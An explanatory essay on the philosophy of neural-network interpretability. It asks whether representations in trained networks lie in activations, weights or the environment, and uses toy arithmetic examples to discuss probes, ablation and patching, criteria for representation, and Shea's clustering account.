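# What to Analyse as a Representation in a Trained Neural Network: Activations, Weights or the Environment

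## What is a representational vehicle, and where in a trained network could one be?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose the layout of the layers and a training procedure, which adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until most outputs are right. People who study the finished network often say it represents things such as fur in a photograph, the mood of a sentence or the capital of France. Philosophers argued at length about such descriptions of the "connectionist" networks of the 1980s. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out how trained networks produce their outputs, now face the same argument about far larger networks.

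Much of the disagreement is about where representations are located. If a network represents fur, something in or around it must do the representing. The main candidates are the activations an input produces in the network's units, the weights learned in training, and things outside the network. The word "representation" also has no settled definition. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea of a state internal to an agent that has meaning or stands in for something else. Baker, Lange and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, concede that there may be no single concept that suits even all of them.

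### Vehicle and content

A representational vehicle is the state or structure that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams illustrates this standard distinction with a map in a 2024 blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* The lines on the map are the vehicle, and the territory they depict is the content. Printed words work the same way. The word "red" on this line is a vehicle with three letters and is probably black, while its content is a colour. "Rouge" is a different vehicle with the same content.

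Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour, and gives an adding machine as an example. Suppose one physical state of the machine stands for 2 and another for 3. Putting the machine into the first state and then the second causes it to enter a further state, which stands for 5. An engineer could describe these transitions in terms of gears or voltages without mentioning a number. To describe the machine as adding, the engineer also needs a mapping from its physical states to their contents, which are the numbers they stand for.

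One can discuss vehicles before settling what they represent. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses "vehicle" for a potential carrier of content. Theorists usually distinguish vehicles by their effects on later processing. For the brain and mind, Martínez lists proposals as varied as single neurons, the activity of whole populations of neurons, synchronised activity, and even the external world.

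### Why a network does not come divided into vehicles

A reader of English can easily find the representational vehicles on a page because spaces separate the words, the alphabet is public, and readers agree on which differences in the ink matter (differences in typeface usually don't). Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, point out that our whole grasp of representation comes from conventional cases like words, maps and signs, and that problems arise when theorists apply assumptions from these cases to brains and AI systems.

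A trained network consists of numbers and operations on numbers. Engineers divide it into units, layers and weights in order to build it, but these may not be the parts that carry content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons, parameters and other obvious structural components often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles. In a footnote on the adding machine, Egan makes the related point that describing vehicles as symbols, or as nodes in a network, already involves a good deal of abstraction and idealisation from the underlying physical states.

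Machine learning engineers call the numbers in any hidden layer "the representation" of the input, whatever those numbers do afterwards. This operational usage makes it easy to miss the question of which aspect of the layer's activity, if any, is a vehicle. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends the usage as good engineering practice, but argues that anyone who moves from it to the philosophical notion must explain what the representing relation consists in and what fixes the content. It also suggests that causal analysis of a network's workings could help to pick out the vehicles.

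### How a layer computes

A very small network is enough to show the options. It has two inputs. The first, r, is 1 if an object is red and 0 if it is not. The second, o, is 1 if the object is round and 0 if it is not. A hidden layer of two units computes

h₁ = r + o  
h₂ = r − o

and the output is half of h₁ plus half of h₂. The roundness terms cancel, so the output equals r. The network is a detector of red things.

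The weights are the numbers that multiply the inputs. They form the matrix W, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the hidden layer is h = Wx, where x is the input (r, o). Each row of W holds the weights into one hidden unit, and each column holds the weights out of one input, so the first column, (1, 1), belongs to red and the second, (1, −1), to round.

| Object | r | o | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
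| White cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The designer has stipulated what r, o and the output stand for, but no one has stipulated what h₁ and h₂ stand for, which is why the argument is about hidden layers.

A typical layer in a real network also includes constants and a nonlinear function. It computes h = σ(Wx + b), where b is a list of constants set during training and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. With that σ, the small network would give the wrong output for the white ball, because h₂ would become 0 instead of −1 and the output would be one half. The example works only because it is purely linear, which also makes its hidden layer unnecessary, since a single weight from r to the output would give the same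 result. The example illustrates the candidates but is not evidence about large models.

Language models stack many such layers in an architecture called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, sets out the arithmetic. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions, and the output of a block of the form W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, which transforms the list at each position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the original input code and every contribution so far, and nothing in that sum marks which component contributed what.

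### Activations, weights and the environment

The table separates two of the three places where a vehicle could be. The values under h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change from row to row. The two values in a row form the activation vector for that input, such as (1, 1) for the red cube. Since there are two units, each activation vector is a point in a plane, and this plane is the network's activation space. A layer with 4,000 units has a 4,000-dimensional activation space.

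Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. They exist even when the network isn't running. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, therefore distinguishes the contents stored in the weights from the contents of the activation vectors that pass through the network. Despite their name, the attention weights in a transformer, which set how much one position in the text draws on another, are computed afresh for each input, so they belong with the activations. The weights proper are the fixed matrices used to compute them.

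The environment is everything outside the network that affects its behaviour. It includes the object in front of the camera, the training examples whose effects remain in W, and external records, such as a note that a program writes to a file and loads later. The environment usually supplies the content. Whether it can also supply vehicles depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn, and Baker and colleagues allow that the boundary could include the body or parts of the surroundings.

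For the small network, then, at least five things could be the vehicle for "red":

- A single unit. Each hidden unit goes up by one when the object turns red, and if the four objects are equally common, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with redness. But h₁ is 1 for both the red cube and the white ball, and h₂ is 0 for both the white cube and the red ball. Neither unit settles the colour alone, and each varies with roundness just as strongly.
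- The whole activation vector. Both numbers together do settle the colour. The price is that red now has two vehicles, (1, 1) and (2, 0), which don't agree in either place, and each of them settles the shape as well.
- The direction (1, 1). Take any object and make it red without changing its shape. The white cube's vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the white ball's from (1, −1) to (2, 0). The step is (1, 1) both times. Adding h₁ and h₂ measures the position along this line and gives 0 for both white objects and 2 for both red ones; the output is half of that sum.
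- The first column of W. It consists of the same two numbers as the direction, and for good reason, since the hidden layer is r times the first column plus o times the second. Yet it is a different kind of thing. The direction is a way for activity to vary, while the column is a standing part of the network, present even when every object in view is white.
- The red object itself. While the object stays in view the network can get its colour from the input at any time, without storing it.

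The object looks like the weakest of the five candidates, because it would have to stand for its own colour. A note with the word "red" written on it would be a better external candidate. Among the internal candidates, the direction is appealing because it is the only item that varies with colour but not with shape. That pattern depends on the weights, though, and a network with different weights could give the same outputs with its hidden activity arranged differently. More than one candidate may also qualify, since Mallory thinks one network can contain several kinds of vehicle at once.

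The choice has practical consequences. An explanation or monitor based on h₁ alone would not distinguish a red cube from a white ball. Editing the first column of W changes the response to every red object from then on, whereas overwriting an activation changes the response to only one input. Barez and colleagues caution that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.

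### The two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability papers seldom use the word "vehicle". They use "features" instead, both for parts of the network and for parts of the objects it recognises. Williams's blog post collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues. In one passage features are "connected by weights", and in another neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads".

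A single definition can slide between a property of the input and the part of the network that detects it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of how networks pack many properties into few units, introduces features as properties of the input, but finds the term hard to define and offers three working definitions. One of them covers properties to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Its example is that curve detectors turn up reliably in vision models "and so are a feature". This applies the word to the curve detector, which is part of the network, although the definition applies it to the curve, which is a property of the image.

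Later surveys differ on whether a feature is a content or a vehicle. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode, which makes it a content. For the input word "dog", examples would be "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and makes a causal difference to it. This makes a feature a vehicle, and "concept" here means roughly what "content" does. The small network has a feature for red on both definitions, but on the first the feature is redness, and on the second it is most naturally the direction (1, 1).

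*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that "feature" has no consensus definition. It adds that some features concern the output, such as "reach arm" or "open mouth", and others concern the computation between input and output. Researchers often interpret these features in terms of the input anyway. The red detector shows how easily this can happen, because its output always equals r. The direction (1, 1) therefore fits "the object is red" and "produce a 1" equally well in every row of the table.

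Using "feature" only for internal things would remove the equivocation, but it would not pick out the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four internal objects called features: individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few items on a long learned list), and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). A researcher who reports "a feature for red" may have found any of these. The paper attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, which seems correct.

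Definitions can also rule out candidates without argument. Barez and colleagues place features in activation space, so a column of W cannot be a feature, although the same survey treats weights as part of the mechanism that interpretability should explain. Williams and colleagues carefully separate vehicle from content, but they define the vehicle as something internal to the system, which excludes the written note. Martínez's looser usage excludes neither the column nor the note.

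## What shows that a network uses a state as a representation?

Several things in the red detector vary with an object's colour, but this alone presumably doesn't make them representations of red. People who disagree about whether a network represents something often apply different standards to the same data.

Baker and colleagues sort these standards by four aspects of an internal state. A state carries information about something if it statistically depends on that thing. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat that wants to climb out, but not to one looking for food inside. The information is in a usable format if later stages could read it. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need a lot more processing before that identity is easy to read off. Finally, the system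 uses the state if the state causally affects later processing or behaviour.

From these aspects they build three levels of thinking about representation, which they decline to rank because each suits different research.

| Level | What counts as a representation | Typical evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that depends statistically on something | Correlation | Which of many correlated things is the content, and what would be an error |
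| 2. Usability | A state with goal-relevant information that later stages could read | Decoding with a simple model | Whether later stages do read it, and which goals matter |
| 3. Use | A state with a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | Interventions | The exact format and content, and states that only matter for future learning |

The researchers asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference which level they think at and which they publish at. Some visitors said they think at a higher level than they publish at, but none said the reverse. The poll was informal, but its result fits the common habit of measuring a correlation and then discussing the correlated state as if the brain or network used it.

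The levels differ most in how they treat misrepresentation. Words and maps can be wrong, and internal states that could never be wrong would not be much like them. Level 1 has no account of error. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about its location as before. The philosopher Fred Dretske has a stricter notion of information, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out rules out misrepresentation, because a state can carry information only about what is true.

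At Level 2, a representation can be wrong, but only relative to a task that the researcher assumes. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. If the brain's face area responds to sockets as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it correctly represents "face or socket". At Level 2, if its task is to recognise people, the response to the socket is a mistake. At Level 3, researchers look for the state that made behaviour go wrong, such as the one that makes a hand close on empty air as if something were there. Even this may not settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog to catch prey, but they still argue about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

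### What a probe measures

The usual Level 2 tool is a linear probe. The researcher runs the network on many inputs with known labels, records the activation vector h at one layer each time, and trains a small separate model to predict the label from h. The network itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities, and the researcher then tests the probe on inputs left out of training.

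In the red detector, a probe can perfectly decode information that does not affect the output. Suppose a probe tests for roundness, with w = (4, −4) and b = −4. For both balls, h₁ − h₂ is 2, so w · h + b is 4 and the probe gives a probability of 0.98 that the object is round. For both cubes, h₁ − h₂ is 0, so w · h + b is −4 and the probability is 0.02. The probe classifies all four objects correctly, but the output equals r regardless of shape.

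Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns a probe's score into a measure of information. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows h. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for giving the correct label too little probability) cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus the loss is a minimum for the information present. If half the objects are round, H(Z) is 1 bit. The shape probe's loss is about 0.03 bits, so the hidden layer carries at least 0.97 bits about a property that the output doesn't depend on.

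This definition also affects what can be a vehicle. A single activation vector doesn't vary, so it has no mutual information with anything. Harding therefore treats the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs as the primary vehicle. The weights of a trained network likewise carry no information about its current input, because they are the same for every input. Measuring information in weights requires varying something else, such as the training data.

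Finding information about a property in a state is also weak evidence that the network uses it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for the words in a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. It concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, since artificially limiting the probe only makes the estimate of that information worse.

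That is good advice for measuring information. For studying use, however, the probe has to stand in for the network's later layers, and a powerful probe may extract things that those layers could not. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt: somebody else's being able to follow the clues doesn't mean that I can, but if a child can follow them, I surely can too. This is the reason for preferring small linear probes. A small probe's failure shows less than its success, because the later layers might still extract what the probe missed.

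A control task checks whether a probe has memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced the method in 2019, gave each word a random label, so that a probe could do well only by memorising the labels, and compared its accuracy on this task with its accuracy on the real property. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, we would learn little about the network from the first figure. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem: a word's part of speech can often be guessed from the word alone. It measures only what a layer adds to a simple code for the word, and finds that part of speech remains accessible at deeper layers than earlier methods suggested. Neither check rules out that the probe has found something that merely accompanies the property in the probe's training data.

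### Ablation and patching

To find out whether later layers use what a probe has found, researchers change the activations and compare the outputs. Ablation replaces part of the activity with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average. In the red detector, h₁ − h₂ carries the shape and averages 1 over the four objects. Fixing it at 1 while leaving h₁ + h₂ alone gives every red object the vector (1.5, 0.5) and every white one (0.5, −0.5). The shape probe now gives 0.5 for all of them, but the output is still 1 for red objects and 0 for white ones. Fixing h₁ + h₂ at its average instead, which is also 1, makes the output one half for every object. The network therefore uses the colour information in this layer but not the shape information.

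The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value and on which part is ablated. Setting h₁ + h₂ to zero would make a colour probe classify red objects as white with full confidence, because zero is the value that white objects have. Fixing the single unit h₁ at its average of 1 gives the white cube and the red ball the same vector, (1, 0), and an output of one half. This shows that h₁ matters for colour, but it also erases the difference in shape between the two objects.

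Patching uses activity from a second run as the replacement. Suppose one runs the network on the red ball, stores its vector (2, 0), then runs it on the white cube and overwrites (0, 0) with the stored vector before the output is computed. The output changes from 0 to 1. This only shows that colour information passes through the layer, as it must, since there is no other route. It is more informative to copy the position along one direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activation vector is

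h_new = h_base + (u · (h_source − h_base)) u

Patching the white cube's vector along the direction (1, 1) changes it to (1, 1), the vector of a red cube, and the output becomes 1. Patching it along (1, −1) changes it to (1, −1), the vector of a white ball, and the output stays at 0. Patching tests whether the output takes a particular predicted value, whereas ablation mostly tests whether performance gets worse.

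Both probing and intervention have worked on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. As Yetman recounts, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They also found that late in the game the model often computes its move before the board state, most likely because by then nearly every empty square is a legal move. So a network can have a representation without using it for every input.

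An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret, because neural networks often have redundant parts. If two parts can each produce the right output, removing only one of them changes nothing. Yetman points out that researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like and test each part in turn. They should also remove both parts together, since only that would show that the network needs at least one of them.

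### Harding's and Yetman's conditions

Harding combines these methods into three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the activations meet the first criterion.

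For the second, Harding requires an ablation that makes every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Setting h₁ + h₂ to zero fails the first requirement, because the colour probe stays just as certain, and fixing h₁ fails the second. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Removing information about singular and plural should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switched to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its performance might be worse, but that would not be evidence that it had used the information about number.

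A separate intervention tests the third criterion. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT's classification of the sentence improves, the original vector misrepresented the word. Making misrepresentation testable is the most useful part of the proposal. No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, and Harding presents the full conditions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

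Yetman's conditions are similar but leave out misrepresentation. A state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman considers the four conditions jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. He omits misrepresentation because a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether the system using it succeeds. A map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways is good enough for a driver who never leaves them, and someone who systematically misreads a perfect map will reliably get lost. I don't think this counts against Harding, whose criterion only requires that error be possible, because the highway map is still wrong about the side streets even if the driver never uses them.

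Harding and Yetman also disagree about scope. Harding ties each representation to a task, while Yetman wants an attribution to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps with trips between any two points in a city. In an earlier conference abstract, however, Yetman (2024) recommends starting with particular behaviours of a model and attributing representations to explain performance that is robust, systematic and flexible. A state that one can decode but that explains none of the model's behaviour would not qualify as a representation.

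Good performance doesn't show that a network uses a state as a representation either. A woman who drives from an unfamiliar place to her children's school may have used a map, but she may also have tried every route or followed a rule such as always turning right. Sprevak and Fallon describe Kenneth Aizawa's more permissive position that brain scientists may infer unobserved representations when these would explain observed behaviour. This inference is more reasonable for brains than for artificial networks, where researchers can record and change every unit.

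### When patching misleads

Interventions can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for patching along a direction. The problem can arise in a network with only three hidden units, where an object with redness r produces the hidden vector (r, 0, r) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals r and comes entirely from the third unit, because the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is zero for every input.

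Patching from a red object into a white one along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the white object's vector from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1. The patch works perfectly, although its direction leaves out the only unit that normally affects the output. The first unit differs between red and white objects, and the patch moves half of that difference onto the second unit, whose connection to the output the network doesn't normally use. Patching either of these units alone would not change the output. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, both when the models choose which name completes a sentence and when they recall facts.

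Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations count as illusions under the paper's technical definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. They have a point about the definition, because when activity is spread over many units, a good direction may include some activity that doesn't affect the next layer. But the three-unit example still holds, and it suggests checking whether any real object produces the patched vector. No object produces (½, ½, 0), whereas each patch along a direction in the red detector gave a vector that some real object produces.

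*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) used a flexible nonlinear function to select what to patch, where earlier work had mostly used linear directions. Interventions on randomly initialised language models then matched the intended algorithm for the name task 100% of the time, although untrained models cannot do the task. A successful patch is therefore weak evidence when the researcher had great freedom to choose what to patch.

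Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, relate causes in a network to causes in a simpler model to analyse what it takes for the network to implement a computation. They argue that the best way to pursue questions about representation is through generalisation and prediction. Testing whether a patch generalises should catch patches fitted too closely to a few examples, but not the three-unit illusion, where the patch works for every input. Detecting that illusion still requires looking at the vectors.

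### Is a causal intermediary enough?

A state may play a causal role without being a representation. Krakauer and Ramsey (2026) raise this objection to the framework for neuroscience that Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) set out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the argument, the framework overstates what one gains by calling neural states representations, because one can explain and predict just as much by calling them causal mediators, that is, links in the chain from stimulus to response. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, Krakauer and Ramsey conclude that the evidence researchers commonly present for neural representations does not support them, although they accept cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis. Krakauer believes that most intelligent behaviour involves no representation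 at all, since an arctic fox, for example, can survive without thinking about what ice is.

The argument also applies to artificial networks. Ramsey complained in 2017 that researchers count almost any intermediary between a network's input and output as a representation. In the red detector, h₁ + h₂ depends on r and the output depends on h₁ + h₂. These two facts explain every result above, including the ablations and patches. Similarly, an electrician can explain how a doorbell works without calling the current in its wire a representation, even though the current carries information about whether someone is at the door, the bell depends on the current, and a short circuit can cause a false alarm.

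One reply is that the word "representation" is convenient. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that calling a neuron's activity a representation of an edge helps neuroscientists justify focusing on the edge and ignoring everything between it and the neuron. That explains why they use the word, but Krakauer and Ramsey could accept the explanation. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues more ambitiously that a system that behaves adaptively must contain states that reflect the world's structure, because the world can present far too many combinations of features for any system to memorise. If he is right, a capable network contains such states somewhere, but we would still need to find out whether a particular direction or unit is one of them.

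I think the best reply is to concede that causal mediation is not enough and point to experiments that show more. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because of what any of the frog's states represents. If someone made the frog hallucinate a worm by stimulating exactly the right neurons, the hallucination would affect the frog through its content. Similarly, when researchers edit Othello-GPT's activations to flip one square, the predicted moves change as the rules of the game require for the new board. The description "this square is now mine" covers all these changes and predicts what will happen in positions that nobody has tried, whereas a list of separate causal links would need a new entry for every position.

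This partly meets Krakauer and Ramsey's suggestion that the evidence should depend on how higher-level operations use the state. A good candidate vehicle should therefore carry information that a simple probe can read, and changing it should alter the output in the way we would predict from its supposed content, without disturbing much else. The same content should also help to explain what later layers do in many different situations. The red detector fails this last requirement because its only later operation halves h₁ + h₂ and passes the result on. For that network, Krakauer and Ramsey are right, and calling the state a representation adds almost nothing to a description of the arithmetic.

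## Is the vehicle a single unit, a whole pattern or a cluster of patterns?

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers disagreed about whether the success of connectionist networks left much to explain. A sceptic could say that a network simply has enough adjustable weights to fit its training examples, a charge that Shea (2003) calls "brute associationism" in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. He replies that many trained networks also give the right answer for examples outside their training set, which fitting alone would not explain. He thinks representations can explain this, provided one first says which states of the hidden layer are the vehicles. The candidates in that debate were the activity of one unit, the whole activation vector, and a cluster of activation vectors.

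### One small property per unit

The designer of a classifier usually gives each output unit a meaning, such as one unit for red and another for blue. Researchers often read hidden units in the same way. They collect the inputs that most activate a unit, look for what they share, and conclude that the unit represents it. On this reading, the layer's activation vector represents a blend of such small properties, or "microfeatures", each weighted by its unit's activity. The philosopher Paul Churchland's early work treated activation space this way, with each axis measuring how much of one property was present.

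Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption and blames it for much of theorists' trouble with hidden layers. The inputs that activate a hidden unit often have nothing simple in common, so its supposed content becomes a long list of alternatives. Some critics inferred that connectionism leaves no room for ordinary beliefs about ordinary things, though this objection is weak on its own because a network's contents might really be strange. A more serious problem is that, on this assumption, every unit contributes to the content of every activation vector. Adding or removing one unit would therefore change what all the vectors represent, and two networks trained on the same task would rarely share any contents.

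The assumption also implies that networks that have learned nothing have contents. In a network with random weights, each hidden unit responds more to some inputs than to others, so a researcher could compile its list of alternatives before training starts. Shea treats this as a reductio, and it is his most convincing objection.

A unit can carry information without being a vehicle. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* takes an example from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's colour-naming networks. In one version, 96 input units encoded a colour sample's reflectance at 12 wavelengths, with each reading written as an eight-digit binary number. One of these units might hold the third digit of the fifth reading. Its value correlates with many facts about the sample, but it can be sensibly interpreted only together with the reading's other seven digits.

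This example also answers a challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what "distributed" representations are distributed over. If the answer is neurons, Fodor argued, connectionism is only a claim about hardware. If the answer is other representations, connectionism repeats the old idea of building complex concepts out of simple ones. Shea answers that they are distributed over units that carry information but do not represent anything. Training uses the correlations between these units to produce new vehicles.

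### Shea's four requirements

The weights, the layout and the activation function together predict everything a network will do. But two networks that start from different random weights usually finish with weights that show no obvious resemblance, even if both perform the task well. A complete description of one therefore doesn't explain what they have in common. For this reason Shea requires that a vehicle should

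- abstract from particular activation vectors and particular weights;
- capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task;
- be something that other networks trained on the same task can share; and
- help to explain why the network is right about new inputs.

Single units do badly on sharing. Individual whole activation vectors fail the last requirement, because a new input generally produces a vector the network has never produced before. If every distinct vector is a distinct vehicle, the new one has nothing in common with the old ones.

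These requirements suit the purpose of explaining success that many networks share. An engineer who wants to know why one network made a particular mistake does not need its vehicles to occur in other networks too.

### How to find a cluster

Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters in activation space. To find them, the researcher trains the network until it classifies most of the training samples correctly, then fixes the weights. The researcher presents the samples again, records the hidden layer's activation vector for each, and discards the samples that the network still gets wrong. The researcher then calculates the distance between every pair of remaining vectors and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest. Only relative distance matters. The procedure depends on samples from outside the network, although Shea holds that one can describe the resulting clusters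 by internal properties alone.

Nearby points matter because of what the next layer does. It computes σ(Wh + b), where W now stands for the weights out of the hidden layer. For two activation vectors h and h′,

‖Wh − Wh′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖h − h′‖

where ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between them and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The usual choices of σ don't enlarge the difference. So whatever the weights are, two points that are close enough together must have nearly the same effect. Distant points come with no such guarantee, although the weights may happen to bring them together. Shea infers that a network can make progress towards its output categories by moving samples of the same kind closer together at each layer.

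The guarantee is limited, because large weights can turn a small distance between points into a large difference in the next layer's response. Points that are far apart can also produce the same output. In the red detector, the white cube's vector is as far from the white ball's as from the red cube's, yet the output is the same for the two white objects and different for the red one. Shea suggests a correction that he calls processing topography analysis. The researcher measures how much a small movement away from each point changes the next layer's response, then merges or splits clusters accordingly.

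Recordings from real neurons support both the proposal and the correction. *A thesaurus for a neural population code* reports that about 100 clusters of activity patterns preserved over 80% of the information the full patterns carried about a stimulus. Clusters based on how many neurons differed between two patterns did significantly worse than clusters based on a similarity measure learned from the data.

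The proposal has a modest and a radical version. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the centres of the clusters, and every other vector is a combination of these. Mørup (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, builds something similar into a network. Each layer's activity must be a weighted mixture of learned "archetypes", with non-negative weights that add up to one. Ordinary networks do not have this constraint, so they may not work this way.

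In the radical version, all the activation vectors in a cluster count as the same vehicle. Shea compares this with a digital computer, in which any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts might count as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. But a computer's designer makes sure differences within each range have no effect, and no one does this for a hidden layer. Shea accepts that there must be a second, finer level of vehicles where later layers respond to a vector's position within its cluster.

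### NETtalk's vowels and consonants

Shea's main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to convert written English into phonemes, the speech sounds that make up words. To see how its hidden layer organised the samples, they paired each sample with its nearest neighbour in activation space, then paired the pairs, and so on, until they had a tree. The tree's broadest division separated vowels from consonants, and lower branches separated finer phonetic types. The training signal concerned individual phonemes, and the hidden layer did not have this division before training.

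To find the content of a cluster, Shea's rule takes all the training samples that fall into it and looks for a property that meets three conditions:

- the samples in the cluster have it in common;
- it distinguishes them from the samples in the layer's other clusters; and
- it is relevant, as a cause or as part of what makes the answer correct, to whether a sample has the properties that the outputs represent.

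In NETtalk, one cluster represents that the current sound is a vowel and another that it is a consonant. Each cluster's content is a complete claim about the current input, but the vowel cluster has no separate parts that stand for "the current sound" and "is a vowel".

The relevance condition excludes artificial properties. Suppose all the samples in one cluster are red and all those in another are blue. Every sample in the first cluster is then also "red, blue, green or yellow", and every sample in the second is "red, blue, green or purple". These are different properties, but Shea rules them out because such lists do not figure in causal laws or in explanations of what things consist of. He doesn't try to explain the distinction between natural and artificial properties that he relies on, but he notes that other parts of philosophy need it too.

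A cluster misrepresents when a new sample falls into it without having the property the cluster represents. The letter y stands for a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "gym". If NETtalk were given "gym" for the first time and the y fell into the consonant cluster, the hidden layer would represent a vowel as a consonant. The output would usually be wrong too, but a later error could cancel the earlier one. The hidden layer can therefore be wrong even when the output is right, which is an advantage for anyone who, like Harding, thinks that a representation must be capable of being wrong.

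The contents of clusters also help to explain a network's success on new inputs. Shea cites several studies in which new samples fell into the clusters that training samples had already formed, and others in which networks without clear clusters in a hidden layer performed poorly on new samples. He also retells an unpublished case of a network that had learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed badly on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light. The clusters in such a network would represent brightness, even though its designers wanted it to detect tanks.

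NETtalk is weaker evidence than it first appears because the tree of distances, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the output layer uses the separation it reveals. The output weights might depend only on the finer differences between phonemes, and the broad division might be a by-product of vowels resembling one another. Patching between the two clusters could test this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used cluster analysis to understand how the network worked, but according to Shea, modellers who used it this way never clearly claimed that the clusters were vehicles. Shea argued for that claim again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

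### Can anyone compare positions in different networks?

Churchland located content in positions in activation space. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) illustrates the idea with a space divided into one region for each concept, with the most typical example, or prototype, at the centre. Churchland's favourite case was a face-recognition network that Cottrell had helped to develop. Its hidden layer separated faces from other scenes, then male faces from female ones, and then individual people. Points midway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to faces of ambiguous gender.

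Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that a position in activation space has no meaning outside its own network. Two people can have the same thought although their brains are wired differently. But if the axes of activation space fix the content of a point, points in two networks can have the same content only if the networks' axes stand for the same properties. Nobody knew how to match the axes of different networks, and networks with different numbers of units don't have the same number of axes.

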